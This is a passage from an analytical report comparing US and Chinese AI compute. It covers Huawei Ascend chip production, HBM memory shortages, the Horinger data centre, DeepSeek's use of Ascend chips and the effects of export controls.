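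A report in early December 2026 from the Center for Technology and Statecraft reportedly puts OpenAI and Anthropic's compute at five times that of ByteDance's research team and more than 36 times that of DeepSeek. If both ratios are right, ByteDance's researchers have about seven times as much compute as DeepSeek, a difference that a single figure for "Chinese labs" would hide. Lin Junyang, speaking as technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, put the US labs' advantage at one to two orders of magnitude, or 10 to 100 times, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Of the two reported ratios, only DeepSeek's falls within that range. Lin was making a broad remark at a conference, and he presumably wanted more chips, as most researchers do, which may have influenced his estimate.

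Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the US lab's spending on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026 at just under $10 billion. That is more than the $7.6 billion in capital spending that Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, made across all its businesses in the same three months. The two figures measure different things, since Anthropic rents much of its compute and Alibaba is buying equipment that will last for years.

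Chinese labs are limited by money as well as by export controls. Bianews, again citing Rhodium, reports that seven leading Chinese AI developers had combined annualised revenue of about $10.7 billion between March and August, while OpenAI and Anthropic together had more than $100 billion. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent more cash than they brought in during the first half of 2026. If the US government dropped every restriction, Chinese labs would buy many more chips, but most could not afford to buy as many as their US rivals.

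### One of China's largest sites, seen from above

Analysts can use satellite pictures to check claims about individual data centres. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses them to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the building can use. Cottier and Bye left out one zone at Horinger because it had very few cooling units and powerful AI servers would overheat there. The four remaining buildings could supply their computing equipment with 286 megawatts.

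They then looked for signs that the buildings were running, such as vapour above a cooling tower or the coloured smear that a spinning fan leaves in a satellite image, and found them at three buildings. Cottier and Bye estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after they are sold. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. The 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000, mostly because the images show the cooling units but not the chips.

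That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye searched for other big Chinese sites and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, a report in the state-run Global Times, describes a newer system of 100,000 Chinese-made cards in Zhengzhou that had been running for more than a month by late August. The number of cards is a poor measure of computing power, because 100,000 of Huawei's older 910Bs, for example, would equal only about 34,000 H100s.

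Horinger, one of China's biggest sites, reached 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, two years after the largest data centre in Epoch AI's records had 80,000. The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, a level that Colossus 1 had passed by February 2025. That would put Horinger about three years behind, though Huawei may build more than the one building now under construction.

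Horinger is still large enough to train a good model, with about 40 times the computing power of the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used for V3. Labs can also split some work across several sites, especially the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, because each attempt is a separate inference job. Pretraining is harder to split because the chips must constantly combine their results. Horinger's chips probably serve many customers, so no single lab is likely to have all of them.

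### Why electricity does not make up for a shortage of chips

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). China plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030, more than the European Union's entire capacity. In the United States, new data centres can wait years for transmission lines and transformers. OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap", and Elon Musk has predicted that China will eventually have far more computing power than the rest of the world, partly because of its electricity supply.

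However, China's AI chips use very little of that electricity. Horinger needs 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts inside China would draw about 3.8 gigawatts before cooling. The country's power stations produce about 1,210 gigawatts on average, so the chips use roughly 0.3 per cent of the total. Doubling China's electricity supply now would not let its labs train a larger model, because they would have no more chips to power.

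The United States has the opposite problem. A B300 draws 1.2 kilowatts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips. If all 6.89 million B300-equivalents from 2026 went into US data centres, they would need about 16.5 gigawatts, or more than 3 per cent of average US generation. That demand helps explain why US companies complain about power, but OpenAI also wants the government to approve new power stations faster, which gives it a reason to make the gap sound alarming.

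Cheap, plentiful electricity helps China use worse chips. Blablová and Rahman calculate that an Ascend 910C performs about half as many calculations per unit of energy as Nvidia's B200, so the same work needs about twice the electricity, which China can afford. This advantage would become much more valuable if Chinese chipmakers could produce several times as many chips, or if power shortages left US companies with chips they could not switch on. So far, power shortages have not stopped US companies from building ever larger sites.

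## Can Chinese-made chips replace Nvidia's?

If Chinese labs lose access to foreign chips, most of them will have to use Huawei's. Huawei, a telecoms company based in Shenzhen, sells AI chips called Ascend, which already run some of DeepSeek's models for paying customers. Each Ascend is much slower than a current Nvidia chip, but the bigger problem for now is that Huawei can make far fewer chips than Nvidia.

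### Lithography and yield

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that hold the model's parameters. Export controls bar Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, from making advanced AI chips for Chinese firms. Huawei therefore relies on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

Factories print circuits on silicon with light, and the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it cannot sell them to China. SMIC uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower, more expensive and more prone to error. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's process for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to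 stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. Its yield, the share of dies that work, was reportedly below 50 per cent in 2025, against 90 per cent at TSMC, according to Blablová and Rahman. Yield depends heavily on size because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. If a factory leaves D defects per square millimetre, a die of area A has a yield of about

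Y = e^(−DA)

Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70 per cent for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of only 12 per cent. The lower yield of larger dies probably explains why Huawei shrank the ones in its AI chips. The 2025 Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 2026 Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At the phone chip's defect rate, that change would raise the yield from 18 to 35 per cent.

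Many of the 910C's larger dies apparently came from Taiwan. Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company, and a teardown of a 910C found logic dies made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. TSMC has since stopped supplying the shell company.

### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast because thousands of tiny connections link it to the logic die. Nvidia buys it from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect, enough for 1 to 2 million Huawei Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026.

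CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so much of this year's expansion will only show up in next year's chips. In the meantime Huawei has to use whatever memory it can find. Epoch AI estimates its 2026 production like this:

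| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 950PR and 950DT use the same logic dies. Huawei intends the 950PR for reading prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth, and the 950DT for writing answers and training.

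Only 16 per cent of these 1.5 million chips would have Chinese HBM, and even that may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei does not name the source of the HBM it ships under its own brand. Outsiders disagree about what kind of memory the 950PR has. Shan and Patel (2026) tested one and listed its memory as HBM in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, a SemiAnalysis article.

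Shan and Patel also say that only a fraction of Huawei's dies and memory stacks meet the intended specification. Huawei sorts them by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker logic, so it sells many versions of the 950. Nvidia sorts only its logic dies this way.

The shortage has pushed up prices. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the 950DT cost more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) in September, up 20 to 50 per cent from two months earlier. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, which would give the 950DT the same memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000. At the September price, the 950DT offers about half as much memory speed per dollar as the B300.

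Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM, according to Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. The same report describes smugglers bringing HBM into China through Hong Kong and by using decoy processors. Huawei will present its own HBM design at a conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). A good design would help, but a Chinese factory would still have to make the memory in large numbers.

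### How much less does Huawei make than Nvidia?

Epoch AI splits the gap in output into two parts:

gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

The calculation counts only what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM.

| Year | Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte | Nvidia's lead in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
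| 2028 | 11 times | about 9 times | about 100 times |

The memory gap shrinks because CXMT expands and wastes less of what it makes. But Nvidia's logic chips improve so much faster than Huawei's that the gap in output only halves, leaving Huawei at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. By 2028, Huawei's bigger problem is therefore how little computing power it gets from each gigabyte of memory.

The ninefold lead depends partly on a guess about how much memory a future Nvidia chip, Rubin Ultra, will have. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes per chip, but reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. If Nvidia chose 512 gigabytes, it could make only about half as many of these chips from the same supply of HBM. Both its ninefold lead and the hundredfold gap would then shrink considerably, though Huawei would still be dozens of times behind.

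Huawei makes more than Chinese HBM alone would allow. Counting all four rows of the production table, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Without foreign memory, Huawei would have only the 950PRs and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM, which total about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output. That is probably the better estimate of what Huawei could make this year if smuggling stopped and the stockpile were gone.

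More smuggling wouldn't close the gap. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its domestic supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be 11 per cent of Nvidia's. If China expanded HBM production 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

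### The Council on Foreign Relations forecast, a year later

In December 2025, McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, forecast that Huawei's total output of computing power would be 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These percentages come from deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei. McGuire's central case has half as many Huawei chips, so it gives Huawei about half the share. A comparison with Epoch AI's later estimates shows how the assumptions have held up:

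| | McGuire, central case | McGuire, generous case | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia chips, 2026 | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 | about 2% | 4% | just under 4% |

McGuire's central case was too low for Huawei in both years. The generous case was right for 2025 and too high for 2026, but it also counted too many Nvidia chips, so the 4 per cent figure was about right. Epoch AI's figures are also estimates, though its total for Huawei matches the 1.5 million chips that Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal.

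The 2 per cent figure for 2027 is harder to judge. It assumes Huawei makes 4 million Ascend 950s, or about 2 million H100-equivalents. That is twice what Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make from Chinese HBM in 2028, so Huawei would need a lot of smuggled or slower memory to reach that number.

McGuire also expected Huawei to keep making the 950 through 2027 and to release its successor, the Ascend 960, only at the end of that year. Huawei has since brought its plans forward. TrendForce (2026) reported in June that the 950DT would reach Huawei's cloud in August instead of the fourth quarter. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027. Huawei says each generation doubles the computing performance of the last.

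An early release of Huawei's 960DT would narrow the gap between individual chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, but that estimate compares Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's 950. Rubin would be about nine times as fast as a chip twice as fast as the 950.

However, the new chip could make the memory shortage worse. The 960DT has twice the computing power of the 950DT, but its 288 gigabytes of memory is three times as much as in the version of the 950DT that Epoch AI thinks Huawei is mostly making this year. Unless Huawei also sells a 960DT with less memory, switching to the new chip would reduce the total computing power it can produce from the same supply of memory.

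In the longer term, Huawei wants to stack two layers of logic circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Its first AI chip with this design is due in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its logic in 2028, using a manufacturing process that packs transistors much more densely. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

### Why one comparison gives three answers

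In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that four Huawei chips were worth one Nvidia chip. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, tested that ratio by comparing the Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB300, and found that it depends on the job:

| What is compared | 950DTs needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory size and speed | about 2 |
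| Raw calculation and inference | 3 to 5 |
| Training a frontier model | 8 to 10 |

Nvidia's GB300 has about twice as much memory as Huawei's 950DT, reads it about twice as fast, and calculates about five times as fast in the same number format. Inference depends mostly on memory speed, so Cunningham estimates the GB300's lead in inference at only 2.9 to 3.3 times.

Cunningham's figure for inference comes from a model, but DeepSeek published measurements from its own service on 1 December. An Ascend 950 earned 117.9 yuan an hour, while a rival chip earned 318.1 yuan, 2.7 times as much. In *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, 赵 (2026) concludes that the unnamed rival is probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200. The B200 is somewhat slower than the GB300, so the result fits Cunningham's estimate well. In *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*, 大G看科技 (2026) notes that the figures come from two hours of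 traffic on one model and one type of server, with an assumed load of 80 per cent.

DeepSeek also published graphs that compare the two chips at different levels of demand. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* reads the following speeds off them, in tokens written per second per chip:

| Users served at once, per chip | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B200 | Ascend as a share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
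| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

With eight users, neither chip is fully used. Software overheads, such as scheduling and communication between chips, take up much of the time and slow the B200 about as much as the Ascend. With more users, the B200's faster memory and calculation make a bigger difference. DeepSeek's service generated 138 tokens a second for each user, which 钛媒体 matches to about 64 users per chip, so the Ascend was probably generating answers at a little under half the B200's speed. When processing prompts, the Ascend reached about 37 per cent of the B200's speed at every load tested, even though its rated calculating speed is only 18 per cent of the B200's.

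Training is much less favourable to Huawei. Calculating speed matters more, and because the chips constantly exchange results, one slow or broken chip holds up all the others. Suppose an Nvidia cluster achieves 40 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed and makes progress 90 per cent of the time, while an Ascend cluster manages 30 per cent and 60 per cent. If the Nvidia chip is five times as fast on paper, its real advantage is

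5 × (0.40 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.60) = 10

Huawei reported the 30 per cent figure for one of its own large training runs, and the other percentages are only illustrations. Nobody has published side-by-side figures for training like DeepSeek's for inference, so the 8 to 10 figure is the least certain of Cunningham's ratios.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system links 8,192 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. But any chip in Nvidia's rack can send data to any other at full speed, while data in Huawei's system has to pass through several layers of shared connections. Epoch AI considers Huawei's large systems its most competitive product, especially for mixture-of-experts models, which can keep different parts of the model on different chips. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well these systems perform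 in training.

### LongCat 2.0: a large model trained on Chinese chips

In June 2026 Meituan, best known for food delivery, said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham checked whether the claim was plausible.

LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model and uses an average of about 48 billion parameters for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meituan trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, so the total is roughly

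6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations (FLOP)

Meituan did not name the chip but said it had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out Huawei's 910C and 950, and leaves the older Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or something similar. A 910B can perform 376 trillion operations a second. If 50,000 of them achieved 30 per cent of that speed, they would finish the run in about 21 days of uninterrupted work. Cunningham assumes that breakdowns, restarts and delays leave 40 to 75 per cent of the time productive, so the run would take 28 to 52 days, with a central estimate of 33.

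The chips' small memory made training harder. At two bytes each, the model's 1.6 trillion parameters alone fill the memory of 50 chips, and training requires storing other data too. Meituan divided the work among its chips in six ways and put part of the model into a large lookup table, which needs memory but little calculation.

Meituan says the run finished without engineers having to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. It did not disclose how long the run took, how often chips failed, what share of their theoretical speed they reached or how much time went into saving and restarting. The run could have taken 33 days or several months, and the longer time would make Chinese chips a far worse substitute for Nvidia's.

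The result is still the best public evidence that a Chinese company can pretrain a very large model without Nvidia. Earlier examples were much smaller. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) describes how Baidu used about 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips to continue training an existing model. However, LongCat performs at about the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, so it does not show that a lab can build a frontier model this way.

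Meituan's cluster may not show that China can make the chips by itself. TSMC is estimated to have made more than 2 million logic dies for the 910B before it cut off Huawei's shell companies, according to Blablová and Rahman. If Meituan used 910Bs, many of them may contain dies made by TSMC. Chinese companies designed the system and made it work, but they might not be able to build the same cluster again using only Chinese-made parts.

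### DeepSeek and Huawei

DeepSeek's experience shows the difference between inference and training most clearly. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips in 2025. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

DeepSeek still kept adapting its models to Chinese chips. For V3.1, it chose an 8-bit number format intended for the next generation of Chinese chips. The Ascend 950 supports such formats, unlike the 910C. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Reuters reported that the company had used Ascend chips for part of the model's training. "Training" could mean anything from pretraining to generating practice answers, and Cunningham found no proof that DeepSeek used Ascends for pretraining.

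The evidence is better for post-training. James (2026) reports in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that the Shenzhen government announced a run on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs that adjusted all of the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning suits Huawei's chips because it is mostly inference.

By December, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling a substantial part of the live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek did not say what share. It released its inference code, so other companies can now run its models on Ascend chips without repeating all the engineering. Users waited only about 0.3 seconds for the first token, but the system had already stored results for 97 per cent of the text they sent and only had to process the rest.

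DeepSeek wants many more of these chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes plans for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, which would cost about $6 billion at the September price. That many chips would be half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and the timing depends on how fast Huawei can deliver them. In September DeepSeek had no plans to train on them. 赵 has since reported, citing several sources, that DeepSeek will train its next major model on the next generation of Ascends.

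Software will partly determine whether that attempt goes better than R2. Programmers have used CUDA, Nvidia's software for writing AI programs, for almost two decades, and Epoch AI considers Huawei's equivalent, CANN, years behind. But Shan and Patel call Huawei's software "mature and well developed". DeepSeek's live service supports their view on inference, but there is no comparable evidence yet for pretraining. Other labs may also find the switch harder than DeepSeek, which has some of the best engineers in China for this work.

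### Higher cost or inability?

Optimists reply that these gaps raise the cost of progress but don't prevent it. A lab with chips one-tenth as good can use ten times as many or wait longer. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pretrain a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of GB300s would take about five days. The final training run may account for a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a model, so Cunningham thinks the whole development process would take 50,000 to 100,000 Ascends for much of a year.

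At the September price, those chips would cost between $1.9 billion and $3.7 billion. Alibaba spends more than that on equipment every three months, so a rich company could afford them. But 100,000 chips would be almost a third of the 950DTs Huawei will make in 2026, and DeepSeek alone wants 160,000 for inference. If all six leading Chinese developers ran such a programme at once, they would need 300,000 to 600,000 chips, but Huawei will make only about 320,000. The optimists are probably right that one or two labs could manage without Nvidia, but until supply grows, the others couldn't get enough chips even if they had the money.

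Frontier training runs also keep getting larger. McGuire notes that their compute has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If that continues, a lab that needs 49 days for a run on 50,000 Ascends would need nearly seven months on the same cluster a year later to hold the same position. Labs could keep improving their models with Huawei's chips, but to keep pace they would need Huawei's output, or the efficiency of their own methods, to grow about as fast as frontier training compute.

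Shan and Patel think DeepSeek will rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software in 2028 or even 2027. McGuire expects the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's to fall to 1 or 2 per cent in 2027, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. All three forecasts could come true, because DeepSeek could switch entirely to Huawei while Huawei made only a small fraction of what Nvidia does. Pretraining DeepSeek's next major model on Huawei's Ascend chips would be a much harder test of the optimists' case than anything DeepSeek has done with them so far.

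## Have chip limits slowed Chinese labs or made them more efficient?

Chinese labs have worked under chip controls since October 2022, and for most of that time they have stayed several months behind US labs. Critics say the lag would have kept growing if the controls had worked. Supporters reply that with unlimited Nvidia chips, Chinese labs would have caught up by now. A steady lag is consistent with both views, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. Other countries don't offer a useful comparison, because the US and China control almost all of the world's AI compute.

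The two accounts lead to different predictions on other points. If a lack of chips holds Chinese labs back, their lag should grow as US labs install chips that China can't buy, Chinese labs should train smaller models, and a lab that loses chips should fall behind labs that keep theirs. If the limits mainly make labs more efficient, Chinese models should achieve more per calculation than US models released at the same time, and the lag should hold steady or shrink each time the limits are tightened.

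Chinese labs' lag behind US labs probably narrowed between 2025 and July 2026 and has widened since. These shifts are weak evidence about the effect of chip limits, because distillation, US release dates and the supply of Chinese chips all changed in the same period.

### Why the effects arrive late

DeepSeek's R1 was a poor test of the US chip controls, though it persuaded many people in January 2025 that they had failed. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, before there were any controls. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) describes a 1-billion-yuan cluster of about 10,000 A100s at Liang's hedge fund. Liang estimates that an Nvidia chip lasts about five years, so a stockpile can hide the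 effect of a ban for years.

A fixed limit on chip speed also holds labs back more every year. The speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips with 16-bit numbers doubles every 1.43 years, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, if a limit started at the speed of the best chip and never changed, a lab that obeyed it would be using chips about one-seventh as fast as the best after four years.

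US chip limits have loosened on paper. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that recent policy changes could shrink the performance gap between controlled and permitted chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. But hardly any H200s had reached Chinese data centres by July 2026, so an analysis that looked for an effect from the date of the rule would start too early.

Some Chinese companies rent chips abroad, which makes the effect of chip limits even harder to judge. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres may offer a better test than anything so far. It should hurt companies that rent abroad, such as Tencent, much more than labs whose chips are in China. If Tencent's next models come late and the other labs' models do not, that would be fairly good evidence that chip limits slow labs down. Existing data centres have until February 2027 to get a licence, so this evidence will take a while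 to appear.

### What Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors

The most detailed evidence that chip limits have hurt Chinese labs comes from a leak. In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent nearly four hours talking to investors, and in July a text that claimed to record the meeting spread across Chinese social media. Feng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek had not confirmed the text was genuine. In October EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) still described it as unconfirmed.

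The text is probably genuine. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, obtained it for China's National Business Daily, and an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for it. Bloomberg could not verify it, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that DeepSeek had suspended its second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by reports of his comments to investors (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*).

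Individual words and numbers deserve less trust, because the text reads like the output of speech-recognition software. In the English version from The Low Down (2026), an investor asks about catching up with the "MILES/office level", probably a garbled reference to Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models. The software could just as easily have gotten a number wrong.

In *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Zhang quotes the founder, Liang, as saying that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources." DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. Liang said the largest Chinese models used tens of billions of parameters for each token, while the world's largest used about 800 billion. To train a model of that size, DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or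 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, and 李 and 温 say this excludes research. Liang said DeepSeek could not afford it even if it spent all of the 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) it was raising.

The claim about cost holds up well for Huawei's chips. At the September price of about 250,000 yuan each, 200,000 of them would cost 50 billion yuan, the whole sum. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek only 16,000 chips. The claim is less obviously true for Nvidia's chips, because 50,000 at roughly $40,000 each would cost $2 billion before servers, networking and any grey-market mark-up. US labs do not publish the size of their models, so the figure of 800 billion must be hearsay or a guess.

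Liang also said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading US labs, with about a twentieth of their compute, and that he hoped to cut the lag to between three and six months. These figures are rough, since the transcript shows him giving estimates from six months to two years in the same answer. Still, he was much gloomier in private than DeepSeek had been in its April technical report, which put V4 about level with two-month-old US models. Liang had a motive to stress the shortage of chips, because he was raising money to buy them, but admitting to a lag of more than a year could also have put investors off.

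Liang blamed this shortage on both export controls and lower investment in China. Export controls probably mattered more for DeepSeek in 2026. Liang said he would happily spend all the new money on chips within six months, but doubted he could find that many at a reasonable price. DeepSeek had no outside investors in 2025, so a lack of money may explain its small stock of chips at that time as well as export controls do.

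The controls had not cut DeepSeek off either. Nearly all the machines it expected in the following months were Nvidia's. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* cites Liang's remark that the big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant chips".

Liang went further and said that differences in talent and model quality also result from differences in compute. He contradicted this when an investor asked about post-training. He said the bottleneck for high-quality data was time, not money or chips, because Chinese labs had only worked on it seriously for about half a year. The ranking of Chinese labs does not follow their compute either. In early December MiniMax, a start-up, had the highest score of any Chinese lab on the Artificial Analysis index, although ByteDance and Alibaba have far more chips.

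### Other Chinese researchers in 2026

Chinese researchers had made similar complaints in public. At a conference in Beijing in January, speakers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups gave a Chinese company less than a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the US leaders within three to five years, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team said serving customers took up the vast majority of its compute, while OpenAI and others put enormous resources into next-generation research. If that is typical, a chip shortage hurts research first, because a company can postpone an experiment more easily than turn away paying users.

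Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, warned that the gap might be widening unnoticed because US companies keep their strongest models private. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had become Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought the world's leading AI company could be Chinese within the same three to five years. He described Chinese researchers as experts at "extracting as much as possible from as few GPUs as possible", but said they lacked the appetite for risk needed to invent the next approach. A shortage of chips could contribute to this caution by making labs avoid experiments that might fail, though Yao blamed attitudes at least as much as chips.

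All of these people would like more compute, which gives them a reason to complain. DeepSeek's failed attempt in 2025 to train a model on Huawei's chips is more concrete evidence. SemiAnalysis says the attempt delayed DeepSeek's next model. With enough Nvidia chips, DeepSeek would have had less reason to try Huawei's, although the Chinese government also wants labs to use domestic hardware.

### How labs save compute

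Mixture of experts probably saves the most. The model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters work on any one token, as Cunningham explains. A conventional model of the same size would need 27 times as much calculation, but the real saving is less than that because a smaller conventional model could match K3's performance. The unused experts also take up memory. At one byte per parameter, holding K3 takes at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which is awkward for a country short of fast memory.

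Sparse attention reduces the computation needed for long texts. Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it. Ordinarily, it compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, or 5 billion for 100,000 tokens. If the model first picks out the 2,000 earlier tokens that look most relevant and compares each token only with them, it needs about 200 million, which is 25 times fewer. Picking those tokens also takes computation, and the method saves nothing on a text of 2,000 tokens. The saving matters most for agents, which have to keep track of long histories of commands and results.

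Low-precision arithmetic reduces the time and memory each calculation takes, but not the number of calculations. DeepSeek trains its models mainly with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit ones, and chips that support them can do the calculations about twice as fast. But 8 bits can represent only 256 different values, so tiny adjustments to a parameter can be lost in rounding. Labs therefore keep the quantities most sensitive to rounding in a more precise format.

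Labs can also get more inference out of the same hardware. SemiAnalysis says Chinese companies handle users' requests in very large batches and use separate groups of chips to process prompts and generate answers.

It is harder to show that the controls caused any of this. Google researchers built a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021, before the controls, and Nvidia's H100 already supported 8-bit training. Chip scarcity could explain why Chinese research shifted towards compute-saving methods after 2022, but so could demand for cheap models. Liang gave both reasons. He said that making a model more efficient lets DeepSeek train a larger one on the same chips, whereas a big company can simply add resources, and that his staff want ordinary people to be able to afford their models. The controls probably made Chinese labs adopt these methods sooner and develop them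 further, but nobody has shown by how much.

### How much compute did Kimi K3 need?

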